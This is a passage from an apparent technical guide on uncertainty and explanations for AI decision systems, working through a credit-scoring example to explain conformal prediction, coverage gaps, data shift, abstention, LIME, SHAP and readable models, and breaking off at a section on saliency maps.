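Even a perfectly calibrated 35% leaves open whether A will repay. Some applicants with the same three problems default for reasons that aren't in the file. Statisticians call this uncertainty in the data aleatoric. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) makes it measurable by constructing cases whose exact probabilities are known. In one, a credit memo omits some of the information that determines whether a company defaults, and the chance of default given what remains is exactly 12.3%. Even a perfect model could only give that figure, without identifying which companies will fail.

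Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, affects the percentage itself. The company derived A's 35% from 70 defaults among 200 people. By the usual formula for sampling error, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 28% and 42%, a range that includes the bank's limit of 30%. With 7,000 defaults among 20,000 people, the range would shrink to between 34% and 36%, clearly above the limit.

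The distinction matters to an officer because the remedies differ. More records of other people's loans would narrow the range around 35% but wouldn't show whether A will repay. New information about A, such as savings at another bank, might help predict that. "35%" alone looks the same whether it comes from 200 cases or 20,000, so the screen could also show "70 of 200 similar applicants defaulted" and the range.

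Rankings can also hide a lack of precision. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) ranked pools of 1,000 job candidates, of whom recruiters would see 50. Single scores put the candidates in a strict order, but when the ranking accounted for uncertainty in the scores, most candidates were indistinguishable and the best formed clusters. A recruiter who assumes that the candidate in place 50 is better than the one in place 51 may be mistaking noise for a real difference.

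### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible outcomes, built so that the set contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. That frequency is its *coverage*. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, and interest in it has exploded in the last ten years or so. It works on top of any existing model. The common version, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, call split conformal prediction, uses one part of the data to train the model and another to measure its errors. For the credit model, with 90% coverage, it goes like this:

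1. Take 99 past applicants with known outcomes whom the model did not see in training.
2. Give each an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. If an applicant with a 15% risk of default repaid, the model had given repayment 85%, so the error score is 0.15. If the same applicant defaulted, it is 0.85.
3. Sort the 99 error scores from smallest to largest. Add 1 to the number of cases and multiply by the coverage, rounding up if necessary. That gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so take the 90th smallest error score. Suppose it is 0.60.
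4. For a new applicant, include every outcome with an error score of at most 0.60, which means every outcome to which the model gives at least 40%.

The model gives A a 54% chance of default and a 46% chance of repayment. Both are above 40%, so A's set is "default or repay". An applicant with a 24% risk of default has a 76% chance of repayment, and the set contains only "repay". (The eight possible scores can't produce an error score of exactly 0.60, but any threshold from 0.54 to just under 0.76 gives the same two sets.)

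Once A's true outcome is known, A has an error score too, which makes 100 in all. If A is drawn from the same population as the 99 past cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest, in which case A's set contains the true outcome. This holds however good the model is, although a poor model tends to produce larger and less useful sets. With fewer than nine past cases, the required rank is higher than the number of cases, so the method can only list every outcome.

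If the output is a quantity, the method produces a range. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor telling a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg.

These sets are easy to misread. "Default or repay" means that the method can't exclude either outcome at this level, not that the odds are even. The set also doesn't reflect the bank's lending policy. With the same threshold, a default risk of 35% would give the set "repay", but the bank would refuse the loan because its limit is 30%. Both results make sense, since the applicant will probably repay but the risk is still higher than the bank accepts. The manual needs to explain this difference to officers who see "repay" next to "refused".

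When there are more than two possible outcomes, a conformal prediction set may contain some that an expert would rule out. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had chosen. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it is also unclear how much such sets help people decide.

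### Coverage is an average

The main weakness of the guarantee is that it holds only on average across applicants, as the applicant with the 24% risk shows. If that score is calibrated, about 24 of 100 such applicants default, and the prediction set "repay" is wrong for all of them. Coverage in this group is therefore about 76%, and the method still reaches 90% overall because coverage is above 90% in other groups.

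Suppose 1,000 people apply, and coverage is 92% for 900 of them and 72% for the other 100. The sets are right for 828 people in the large group and 72 in the small one, or 90% overall. The guarantee holds, but people in the small group are 3.5 times as likely to get a wrong set. Barber and colleagues give an extreme case in which a doctor's predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25 as long as they were right often enough for older patients.

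Bin Tareaf and colleagues found such gaps in the heart attack data. With a target of 90%, coverage was about 94% for women and 86% for men. It was 99% for people aged 18 to 39 and 82% for those aged 60 and over, so the people at the highest risk had the least reliable sets.

The sets are least reliable for rare outcomes. Singh and colleagues tested the method on records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted. The sets were supposed to include the true outcome 90% of the time, but they included "default" for only 57.7% of the customers who defaulted. Because most customers repay, their error scores largely determine the threshold. On data about truck parts, where 1.7% of cases are failures, the sets from some models covered fewer than 1% of the failures.

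The remedy is to run the procedure separately for each group or outcome, with its own error scores and threshold. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. With a separate threshold for each outcome, coverage of the Taiwanese defaulters rose to 90.3%. However, separate thresholds also produce more sets without a clear answer. Across Singh and colleagues' 15 datasets, the share of sets containing both outcomes or neither rose from 12.5% to 38.3%.

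A set can be empty when a group is very predictable. If the threshold for young adults is 0.05, only outcomes with a probability of at least 95% enter the set, so a young person with a 10% risk gets an empty set because neither outcome is that likely. In the heart attack study, separate thresholds by sex and age brought every group to 90% coverage but left 9.5% of the youngest with an empty set. Among people aged 60 and over, the share whose set contained both answers rose from 59% to 71%.

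Providers can't keep dividing people into smaller groups until the guarantee applies to each individual. Barber and colleagues build on earlier proofs to explain why. If inputs such as income can take any value, no past applicant matches the new one exactly, and without assumptions the risk could jump at exactly the new applicant's values. A method that guaranteed coverage for every individual would therefore have to give ranges of infinite length on average. When the output is one of several possible outcomes, the equivalent is a set that lists all of them, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls completely uninformative.

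Weakening the guarantee doesn't help much. Suppose a doctor wants 95% coverage for every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do this much better than simply aiming for 99.5% coverage overall, which generally makes the ranges extremely wide.

Providers can name the groups in advance. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that aims for the target coverage in every group on a finite list, even when the groups overlap. A bank could list self-employed applicants and applicants under 25, for instance. The credit model is an unusually easy case because its inputs allow only eight kinds of applicant, and the company could calibrate each kind separately if it had enough records. A manual should therefore name the group that a coverage figure applies to, and an officer should never read "90% coverage" as 90% certainty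 about the person in the file.

### When the data shift

The symmetry argument depends on new cases coming from the same population as the held-out ones. If the bank calibrates its sets on loans from prosperous years and a recession follows, applicants with the same file may default more often, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in the mix of outcomes is enough to break the guarantee.

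*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on smartphone photos after training it on skin images taken with a dermatologist's magnifying instrument. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each diagnosis equal weight, fell from 74% to 55%. Its calibration also worsened, and its conformal sets became less precise. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* found that the coverage of its conformal sets was near the target on the original data but too low on two outside collections of eye images. In one of these collections, the failures were concentrated in severe disease.

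Coverage can also collapse when a model is used on a different patient population. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models on 400 records from a hospital in India, where 62.5% of the patients had chronic kidney disease, and applied them to 97 patients in Boston, of whom 23.7% had the disease. Coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%. This was a deliberate stress test, with very few patients and seven of the 24 inputs missing, so the figures don't predict performance in an ordinary hospital. But they show that the prediction sets may give no sign of a problem. One model returned only one possible answer for each Boston patient, which signals confidence, and was wrong about three quarters of them.

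Time doesn't always have this effect. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey. The models still detected about 86% of those who had had a heart attack, against a target of 85%.

Correcting mathematically for the shift to a new setting may not be enough. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, coverage stayed at about 85% after such a correction, against a target of 95%. Recalibrating on fresh cases from the new setting works better. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated its prediction sets on 1,000 images from an outside collection and reached 90.2% coverage on another 1,000, against a target of 90%.

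Recalibration needs the deployer's help, because the bank or hospital has the new cases and their outcomes. The provider can supply the procedure and state in the instructions when to repeat it. Those instructions must cover known circumstances that affect accuracy. For loans, outcomes may take years to arrive, so recalibration will lag behind changes in the economy.

### Declining to answer

A system can decline to answer some cases, which is called *abstention*. In the rule Singh and colleagues use, the system acts on an outcome if it is the only one in the set, and sends the case to a person if the set contains both outcomes or neither. Under this rule, the applicant with the 24% risk would get a loan automatically, and A's file would go to the loan officer.

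A system can meet its coverage target while leaving most cases for people to decide. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) achieved coverage near 90% in predicting premature births, but 72.7% of its sets contained both outcomes. In *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026), about a third of the sets did. The share of cases left to people can also grow in a new setting. Shakir and colleagues' skin model decided a smaller share of cases itself on smartphone photos than on the original type of image. The preterm birth study recommends reporting coverage together with set size, abstention rate and the accuracy of single-answer predictions.

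The last figure matters because overseers may assume the cases a system keeps are safe. In the heart attack study, the system with a single threshold gave one answer for about 41% of people aged 60 and over, and 44% of those answers were wrong.

Whether abstention helps depends on how much the reviewer improves on the model's decisions. Singh and colleagues assumed that overlooking a defaulter costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and that a review costs half as much as a false alarm. Under these assumptions, sending unclear cases to a person reduced expected losses on the Taiwanese data by 13.6% compared with choosing the best cut-off. The main calculation assumes that reviewers are always right. If they make mistakes, the savings remain only if they err in fewer than about 18% of cases.

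This condition is hard to meet for a loan officer who sees the same three facts as the model. If A's case is unclear because of uncertainty in the data, rereading the file won't resolve it. The officer has to be able to get new information, for example by calling the applicant or asking for a bank statement.

A system can help by stating what information is missing. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) distinguishes refusing to score a candidate from requesting a particular item, such as proof of a certificate. It also warns that missing evidence is not the same as contrary evidence. In the credit example, a file without employment dates does not prove short employment, so the system should ask for the dates instead of adding 4 points. A gap justifies withholding a score only if it matters for the decision, as a missing mandatory licence might but a missing phone number would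 not.

### Warnings for unusual inputs

A model can assign high confidence to a case unlike anything in its training data. If there are only two possible outcomes, their probabilities have to add up to 100% however strange the input is, and the model can still give one of them 95%. Providers can therefore add a separate check that warns the overseer when an input is unusual.

Such checks are not yet dependable for images. Shakir and colleagues found that their system had limited success in distinguishing pictures of skin conditions outside the four classes it had learned from pictures of those within them. They did not use this check to decide which cases the system should pass on.

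An empty conformal set is also an uncertain warning. Singh and colleagues treat it as a sign of an atypical case and refer the case to a person. But in the heart attack study, the empty sets appeared among the youngest people, who had the lowest risk and whose answers may not have been unusual. An officer who assumed that every empty set meant an unusual file would often look for a problem that isn't there.

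Simple checks can catch many problems in tabular data. The software company could warn the officer when an applicant's income is outside the range in the training data, or when the system has filled gaps in the file with average values. Eniolade's models received average or most common values for seven inputs that the Boston records lacked. A message reading "7 of 24 inputs missing" would have appeared for all 97 patients, including those for whom a model returned a single wrong answer.

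## Feature attributions and models simple enough to read

Even with a calibrated score and a range around it, the loan officer doesn't know why A's score is 54%. The software company can provide the reasons by building a model whose arithmetic the officer can follow, or by keeping a more complicated model and adding a program that estimates how much each input contributed to the score. These estimates for a single output, one number per input, are called a *feature attribution*.

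### Models that people can read directly

A *scorecard* lists a few facts with points beside them, and the user adds up the points. Experts have drawn up scorecards by hand since at least the 1920s, and algorithms can now build them from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a five-line scorecard that estimates the chance that the police will arrest someone within three years of release. Two or more earlier arrests add a point, an age of 18 to 24 adds another, and an age of 40 or over subtracts one. A 22-year-old with three earlier arrests, none of them for breaking a local ordinance, has 2 points, which a table converts into a risk of 73.1%.

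A *decision tree* is a series of questions that leads to an answer. In the credit example, two questions reproduce every decision. The first is whether the applicant has high debt, and the second, for those who do, is whether they have missed a payment. The bank refuses applicants with high debt and a missed payment and lends to everyone else. The officer can see from the tree that short employment never affects a decision.

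An *additive model* has a separate curve for each input, which turns the input's value into a contribution, and the model adds up the contributions. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use a version that also has terms for pairs of inputs:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here β₀ is the starting value, f_j is the curve for input j, f_ij is the term for a pair of inputs, and g sets the scale on which the model adds these terms. The credit model has this form, with percentage points as the scale. A's sum, 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 4, therefore explains the 54% exactly, and the officer can see that the largest item, 20, comes from the combination of high debt and the missed payment.

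Real additive models are often harder to read because they add up contributions on the log-odds scale, where a contribution of 0.69 doubles the odds. That raises a risk of 5% to about 9.5%, but a risk of 50% to about 67%. An officer therefore can't translate "missed payment: 0.69" into a fixed number of percentage points. If the provider converts each contribution to percentage points for display, the points shown for each input depend on the order in which the contributions are added.

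Size also affects whether people can understand a model. An officer can check any line of a 300-line sum but will not understand the sum as a whole. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough.

### LIME

Many models have no such sum to show. A bank may use hundreds of decision trees that correct one another, or a neural network. For these, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It approximates the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single case:

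1. Make many variations of the case by switching some of its features off.
2. Run the complicated model on each variation and record the score.
3. Give variations more weight the closer they are to the original case.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME selects the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how far g is from the complicated model f on the variations, weighting each variation by its closeness π. Ω penalises complexity, for example by limiting the number of inputs g uses.

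Applicant A has three problems, so switching them on and off gives the eight combinations in the credit example's table. Suppose LIME uses each combination once and cuts its weight to a third for every problem that it removes. The best-fitting linear model then gives the missed payment 30 points, debt 25 and short employment 4. Other weights produce other answers:

| Weight factor for each problem removed | Missed payment | High debt | Short employment |
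|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all combinations count equally) | 25 | 20 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 30 | 25 | 4 |
| 1/9 | 33 | 28 | 4 |

A straight line can't capture the extra 20 points for having both debt and a missed payment, so LIME's result depends on how large a neighbourhood it uses. With the factor of a third, the simple model gives A about 53%, close to the original 54%. It gives an applicant with no problems about −6%, which is impossible, but it is only meant to be accurate near A.

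Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear model may be faithful if the complicated model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the user the result. With more inputs, LIME has to draw its variations at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanations.

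LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, which gave no sign of a problem, but LIME's explanation for one post listed words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". In the training data, 99% of the posts containing "Posting" were about atheism.

### SHAP and Shapley values

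SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is based on a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a *reference*, such as a typical applicant. SHAP moves from the reference to the applicant one input at a time and records how much the score changes at each step. Because the change can depend on the order, it averages over all possible orders. The average for an input is its Shapley value:

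φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T and i) − v(T) ]

T runs over every group of inputs that leaves out input i, |T| is the number of inputs in T, and n is the number of inputs in total. v(T) is the score when the inputs in T have the applicant's values and the others have the reference's. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in T come before i.

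For A's high debt, with a reference person who has none of the three problems, the calculation has four lines:

| Inputs changed before debt | Score before | Score after | Increase | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 15% | 10 | 1/3 |
| missed payment | 20% | 50% | 30 | 1/6 |
| short employment | 9% | 19% | 10 | 1/6 |
| missed payment and short employment | 24% | 54% | 30 | 1/3 |

The weighted average for debt is 20 points. The same procedure gives 25 for the missed payment and 4 for short employment. The three values add up to 49, the difference between A's 54% and the reference person's 5%. SHAP has in effect split the extra 20 points equally between debt and the missed payment.

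Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that give each input one number and add them up, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers add up to the model's output (local accuracy). An absent input gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its number does not fall (consistency). LIME's usual settings can violate local accuracy or consistency, as its 53% for A illustrates.

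The proof guarantees unique values only once someone has decided what it means for an input to be "absent". Calculating the values exactly can also take a lot of computation, because three inputs have 8 combinations but 30 have more than a billion. For most complicated models, the software therefore estimates the values from a sample.

### The choice of reference

The company can obtain quite different numbers for A without making any mistake:

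| Calculation | Missed payment | High debt | Short employment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, reference person with no problems | 25 | 20 | 4 | 49 |
| Removing one problem at a time from A's file | 35 | 30 | 4 | 69 |
| SHAP, reference person with high debt only | 35 | 0 | 4 | 39 |

The 25, 20 and 4 are fair shares of the gap between A's score and that of a person without problems. An officer could easily mistake them for forecasts of how the score would change if A's file changed. Suppose A asks whether paying off the debt would be enough to get the loan. The officer subtracts 20 from 54, gets 34%, which is still above the bank's limit of 30%, and says no. But without the debt A would score 24%, and the bank would grant the loan.

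Removing one problem at a time answers A's question correctly, because 54 − 30 is 24. But the numbers for the debt and the missed payment can't be added. The extra 20 points disappear when either problem is removed, so both inputs get the full 20 and the sum is more than A's whole score. An officer who subtracted both numbers to find A's score with both problems solved would get −11%, when the correct figure is 9%.

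The zero for debt in the last row is also right, because A and the reference person both have high debt, so debt can't explain any difference between them. An officer could still think it means that the model ignores debt, or that A's debt is harmless. The display can prevent this by adding "compared with an applicant who also has high debt".

SHAP software usually compares the applicant with a sample of cases from the training data instead of one person. Suppose 40% of these cases have high debt, 20% have a missed payment and 50% have short employment, independently of one another. Their average score is 15.6%, and A's values become 23.2 for the missed payment, 13.2 for debt and 2 for short employment. Debt now looks much less important than the missed payment, mainly because high debt is more common among the reference cases. An applicant would also get a value for not having a problem,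 such as −2 for long employment.

The best reference depends on what the officer wants to know. Accepted applicants make sense if the officer wants to know why A did worse than people who got loans, and the average applicant makes sense if the officer wants to know what is unusual about A. The provider should choose a reference that suits the officer's task and show the choice on the screen.

Correlated inputs complicate the choice further. Lundberg and Lee fill in missing inputs based on the known ones, but they also allow an approximation that treats inputs as independent, which simplifies the calculation. With that approximation, the software may score people who can't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Without it, an input that the model never uses can receive a large value because it is correlated with one that the model does use. For example, a postcode could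 appear among the reasons for a refusal even if the model doesn't use postcodes.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explained models to customers and managers. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared less about the size of the attributions than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing and one in which it counted against.

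The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposing rankings for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs than on the reoffending data, which had seven. For a model that sorted news articles and took each word as an input, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top words.

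Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When they favoured one explanation in a pair that included SHAP, they chose SHAP about two thirds of the time. The participants build or study models, so a loan officer with two conflicting charts would probably do no better.

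*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods by arguing that many of them calculate different quantities and so should not be expected to agree. Disagreement indicates a fault only if the methods explain the same output and use the same reference and the same way of filling in missing inputs. The credit example supports this, since all three rows of the table above are correct. But the defence helps the developer more than the officer, who sees a bar chart labelled "reasons" and cannot tell which quantity it shows.

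*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. The officer would then see fewer conflicting charts, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can make the same mistake. A provider would do better to choose one method for a stated question and check its explanations against the model.

### The impossibility theorems

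*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether users can work out from an attribution how a model would respond if an input changed. This can be impossible even for a model with one input. Suppose a model predicts default from income alone. It gives an applicant who earns €30,000 a 20% chance of default, and its average prediction over the reference cases is also 20%. SHAP's values must add up to the difference between these two figures, so income gets 0. The attribution would be 0 whether the model predicted 10%, 20% or 30% at €31,000.

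Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its numbers add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the number its function would receive alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a neural network's rate of change along a path from the reference to the case.

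Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two ways a model could behave near the applicant, such as risk rising with income or falling with income, some models with the first behaviour have the same attributions as some with the second. A rule that guesses the behaviour from the attribution alone cannot distinguish these models. Its guaranteed rates of correct guesses for rising and falling models therefore add up to at most 100%, the same total as a coin toss.

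The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some reference cases lie outside that neighbourhood. The result extends to inputs that take separate values, if there are more than a few of them.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in any given way near the applicant and take simple, piecewise straight shapes elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

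The credit model meets neither condition, since its inputs are yes or no and its formula is fixed. Most methods also describe linear models correctly. The theorem therefore matters for neural networks and similarly flexible models, and even there it only limits what an attribution can guarantee. Attributions might still work for some models trained on real data.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals. They tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. On tabular data, LIME and methods based on the model's local rate of change sometimes did much better, but not reliably. On images, no method beat chance.

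Their remedy is to change the input and run the model again, many times if necessary. In one calculation, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which a model was sensitive to small changes in ten inputs, without false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. Testing a change to A's debt takes only one run.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) also prove, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, that for some models Shapley values rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. They call an input irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of facts that is sufficient for the decision. A's debt and missed payment are sufficient for refusal, so short employment is irrelevant, and its 4 points affect only the score. SHAP reasonably ranks it last in this case.

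Defenders reply that Shapley values and relevance are two different kinds of importance. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva answer that they can't see what the values could then mean without misleading decision-makers. This goes too far, since A's 25, 20 and 4 have a precise meaning as averages over all orders. But few officers will need such an average. They want to know whether an input mattered to the decision or what would happen if it changed, and a correct Shapley value can mislead them about both.

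### Attributions that change from run to run

An officer who opened A's file twice and saw different reasons would rightly distrust them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) measured how often this happens when SHAP estimates its values from samples. With one neural network and a large credit dataset, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs on the same applicant. A better way of choosing the reference cases reduced this to 32.0%. On the smaller German credit data, the top-ranked input stayed the same about 96% of the time. Another bank's results may not carry over, so a provider should repeat the calculation on its own model and data.

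Using more samples or a fixed set of reference cases can reduce this instability. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP produced more stable rankings than the other methods tested for decision trees and logistic regression.

Retraining a model can change which inputs SHAP ranks highest, and better sampling can't solve this. Suppose a file contains both total debt and monthly debt payments, which rise and fall together. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the total, and the next a model that relies on the payments, with equally good predictions. SHAP would describe each model correctly but rank the two inputs in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that with such inputs no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and reports that the most important input changed in 68% of 77 public datasets.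 The paper explicitly does not attribute the problem to SHAP.

Its solution is to train many models and average their attributions, so that the two debt measures get about equal attributions. If the bank scores applicants with only one of the models, the average doesn't describe that model faithfully. The company could also score applicants with the average of the models, or it could combine the two debt measures into a single line labelled "debt". Combining them takes some care, because *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that exact Shapley values for inputs that duplicate each other need not approach the values that a model without the duplicate would give.

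### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks effort spent explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions is misplaced. She argues that a separate explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation is right for 90% of cases, the user doesn't know which 10% are wrong.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well while naming the wrong inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She replies that COMPAS might not use race, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

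She also points out that complexity makes mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person, so if clerks get 1% of them wrong, more than half of the forms contain an error. Judges must also combine the score with facts it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime, and some may not know these are missing. A list of three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

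Rudin says companies avoid readable models because they take more computing and expert work to build, and because customers won't pay for each use of a model that consists of three short rules. She therefore proposes a legal ban on opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker alternative would only require companies to report how accurate a readable model is for the same task. The AI Act contains neither rule.

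Part of her argument applies less to Shapley values than to LIME. Exact SHAP values always add up to the model's real score, and SHAP does not replace the model with an imitation that is right 90% of the time. But it reduces a complicated calculation to one number per input, and the officer can't work out from those numbers what the model would do with a corrected file. Readable models avoid this loss. A's sum, for example, has a separate item for debt and a missed payment together.

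### The pneumonia model

The best-known example of what people can learn from a readable model comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive model.

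However, a separate system that learned readable rules had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that used the pattern to decide who needed a hospital bed would have sent asthmatics home. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

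Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on data from 14,199 of these patients. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than an ensemble of decision trees (0.846 to 0.849) and logistic regression (0.843). The asthma pattern appeared in one of the model's 56 graphs, which an expert could delete or redraw. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because these patients got care sooner. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s neural network had probably learned these patterns too, and nobody noticed because the rules had picked up only asthma.

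The model's contributions were exact, but they describe the model, not the disease. A doctor who doesn't know this might read "asthma: lower risk" as medical advice. The provider has to have someone with the right expertise go through the graphs before the system reaches a hospital. An attribution for a single patient could also have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk, but only if someone had looked at a patient with asthma.

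### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. With well-prepared tables of meaningful data, she finds little difference in accuracy between methods, and she argues that understanding a model helps developers find errors in the data. Recent comparisons partly support her. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, tested the newer kinds of additive model, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, consider their results strong evidence against a general trade-off.

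*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six kinds of model on 40 datasets. An additive model, in which every term can be inspected, performed as well as XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Their average AUCs were 0.919 and 0.917. Making the model shorter did reduce performance, as two more compact, rule-based models scored 0.006 to 0.014 lower.

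Results for readable models are less favourable in credit scoring. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 AUC points. More recently, developers have trained large neural networks on huge collections of mostly artificial tables. These networks take in a bank's past cases and score new applicants without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. These pretrained networks had the best average results, and gained most where data were scarce or defaults rare.

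The networks are improving quickly. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that two versions of a model from September 2026 took the top two places on TabArena, a general benchmark of 51 datasets, ahead of the same developer's previous generation. The 40-dataset comparison in which the additive model did well included no network of this kind, so it can't show whether readable models still keep up with the best opaque ones.

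A provider therefore has to run the comparison on its own data, and it should try more than one readable model. Billa and colleagues tested seven for yes-or-no predictions on 79 datasets. They found that the ranking changed from one dataset to another, and found no way to predict from the data which model would do best. If the best readable model is within a fraction of a point of the opaque one, the provider will struggle to justify giving overseers an approximate explanation instead of an exact one. If the gap is several points, more applicants get the wrong decision under the readable model, and an attribution with a clearly stated reference may be the better choice.

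Attributions can also help build a readable model. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained XGBoost on records from Lending Club, a US lending platform, and used SHAP to find the inputs that mattered most. They then trained readable models on only ten of those inputs, 88.5% fewer than the original model used, and these performed about as well. The officer would have ten entries to check in each file and would not see any SHAP values.

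## Saliency maps for images

An officer can read ten attributions beside a credit file, but a chest X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels has 102,400 inputs. Software therefore shows their attributions as colours on top of the image, which is called a *saliency map* or heat map. A radiologist might see the X-ray, the output "pneumonia, 81%" and a red patch over the lower part of one lung.

According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, hospitals hope such maps will let physicians see whether a model relies on the areas they would examine themselves or on irrelevant ones.

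Depending on the method, the red patch marks pixels to which the score is sensitive or regions that pushed the score up. It doesn't show what the model responded to there, which could be inflamed tissue, fluid or a medical device that often appears in pictures of sick patients. It also doesn't confirm that the patient has pneumonia, or that any pneumonia is in that spot.

### Plain gradients

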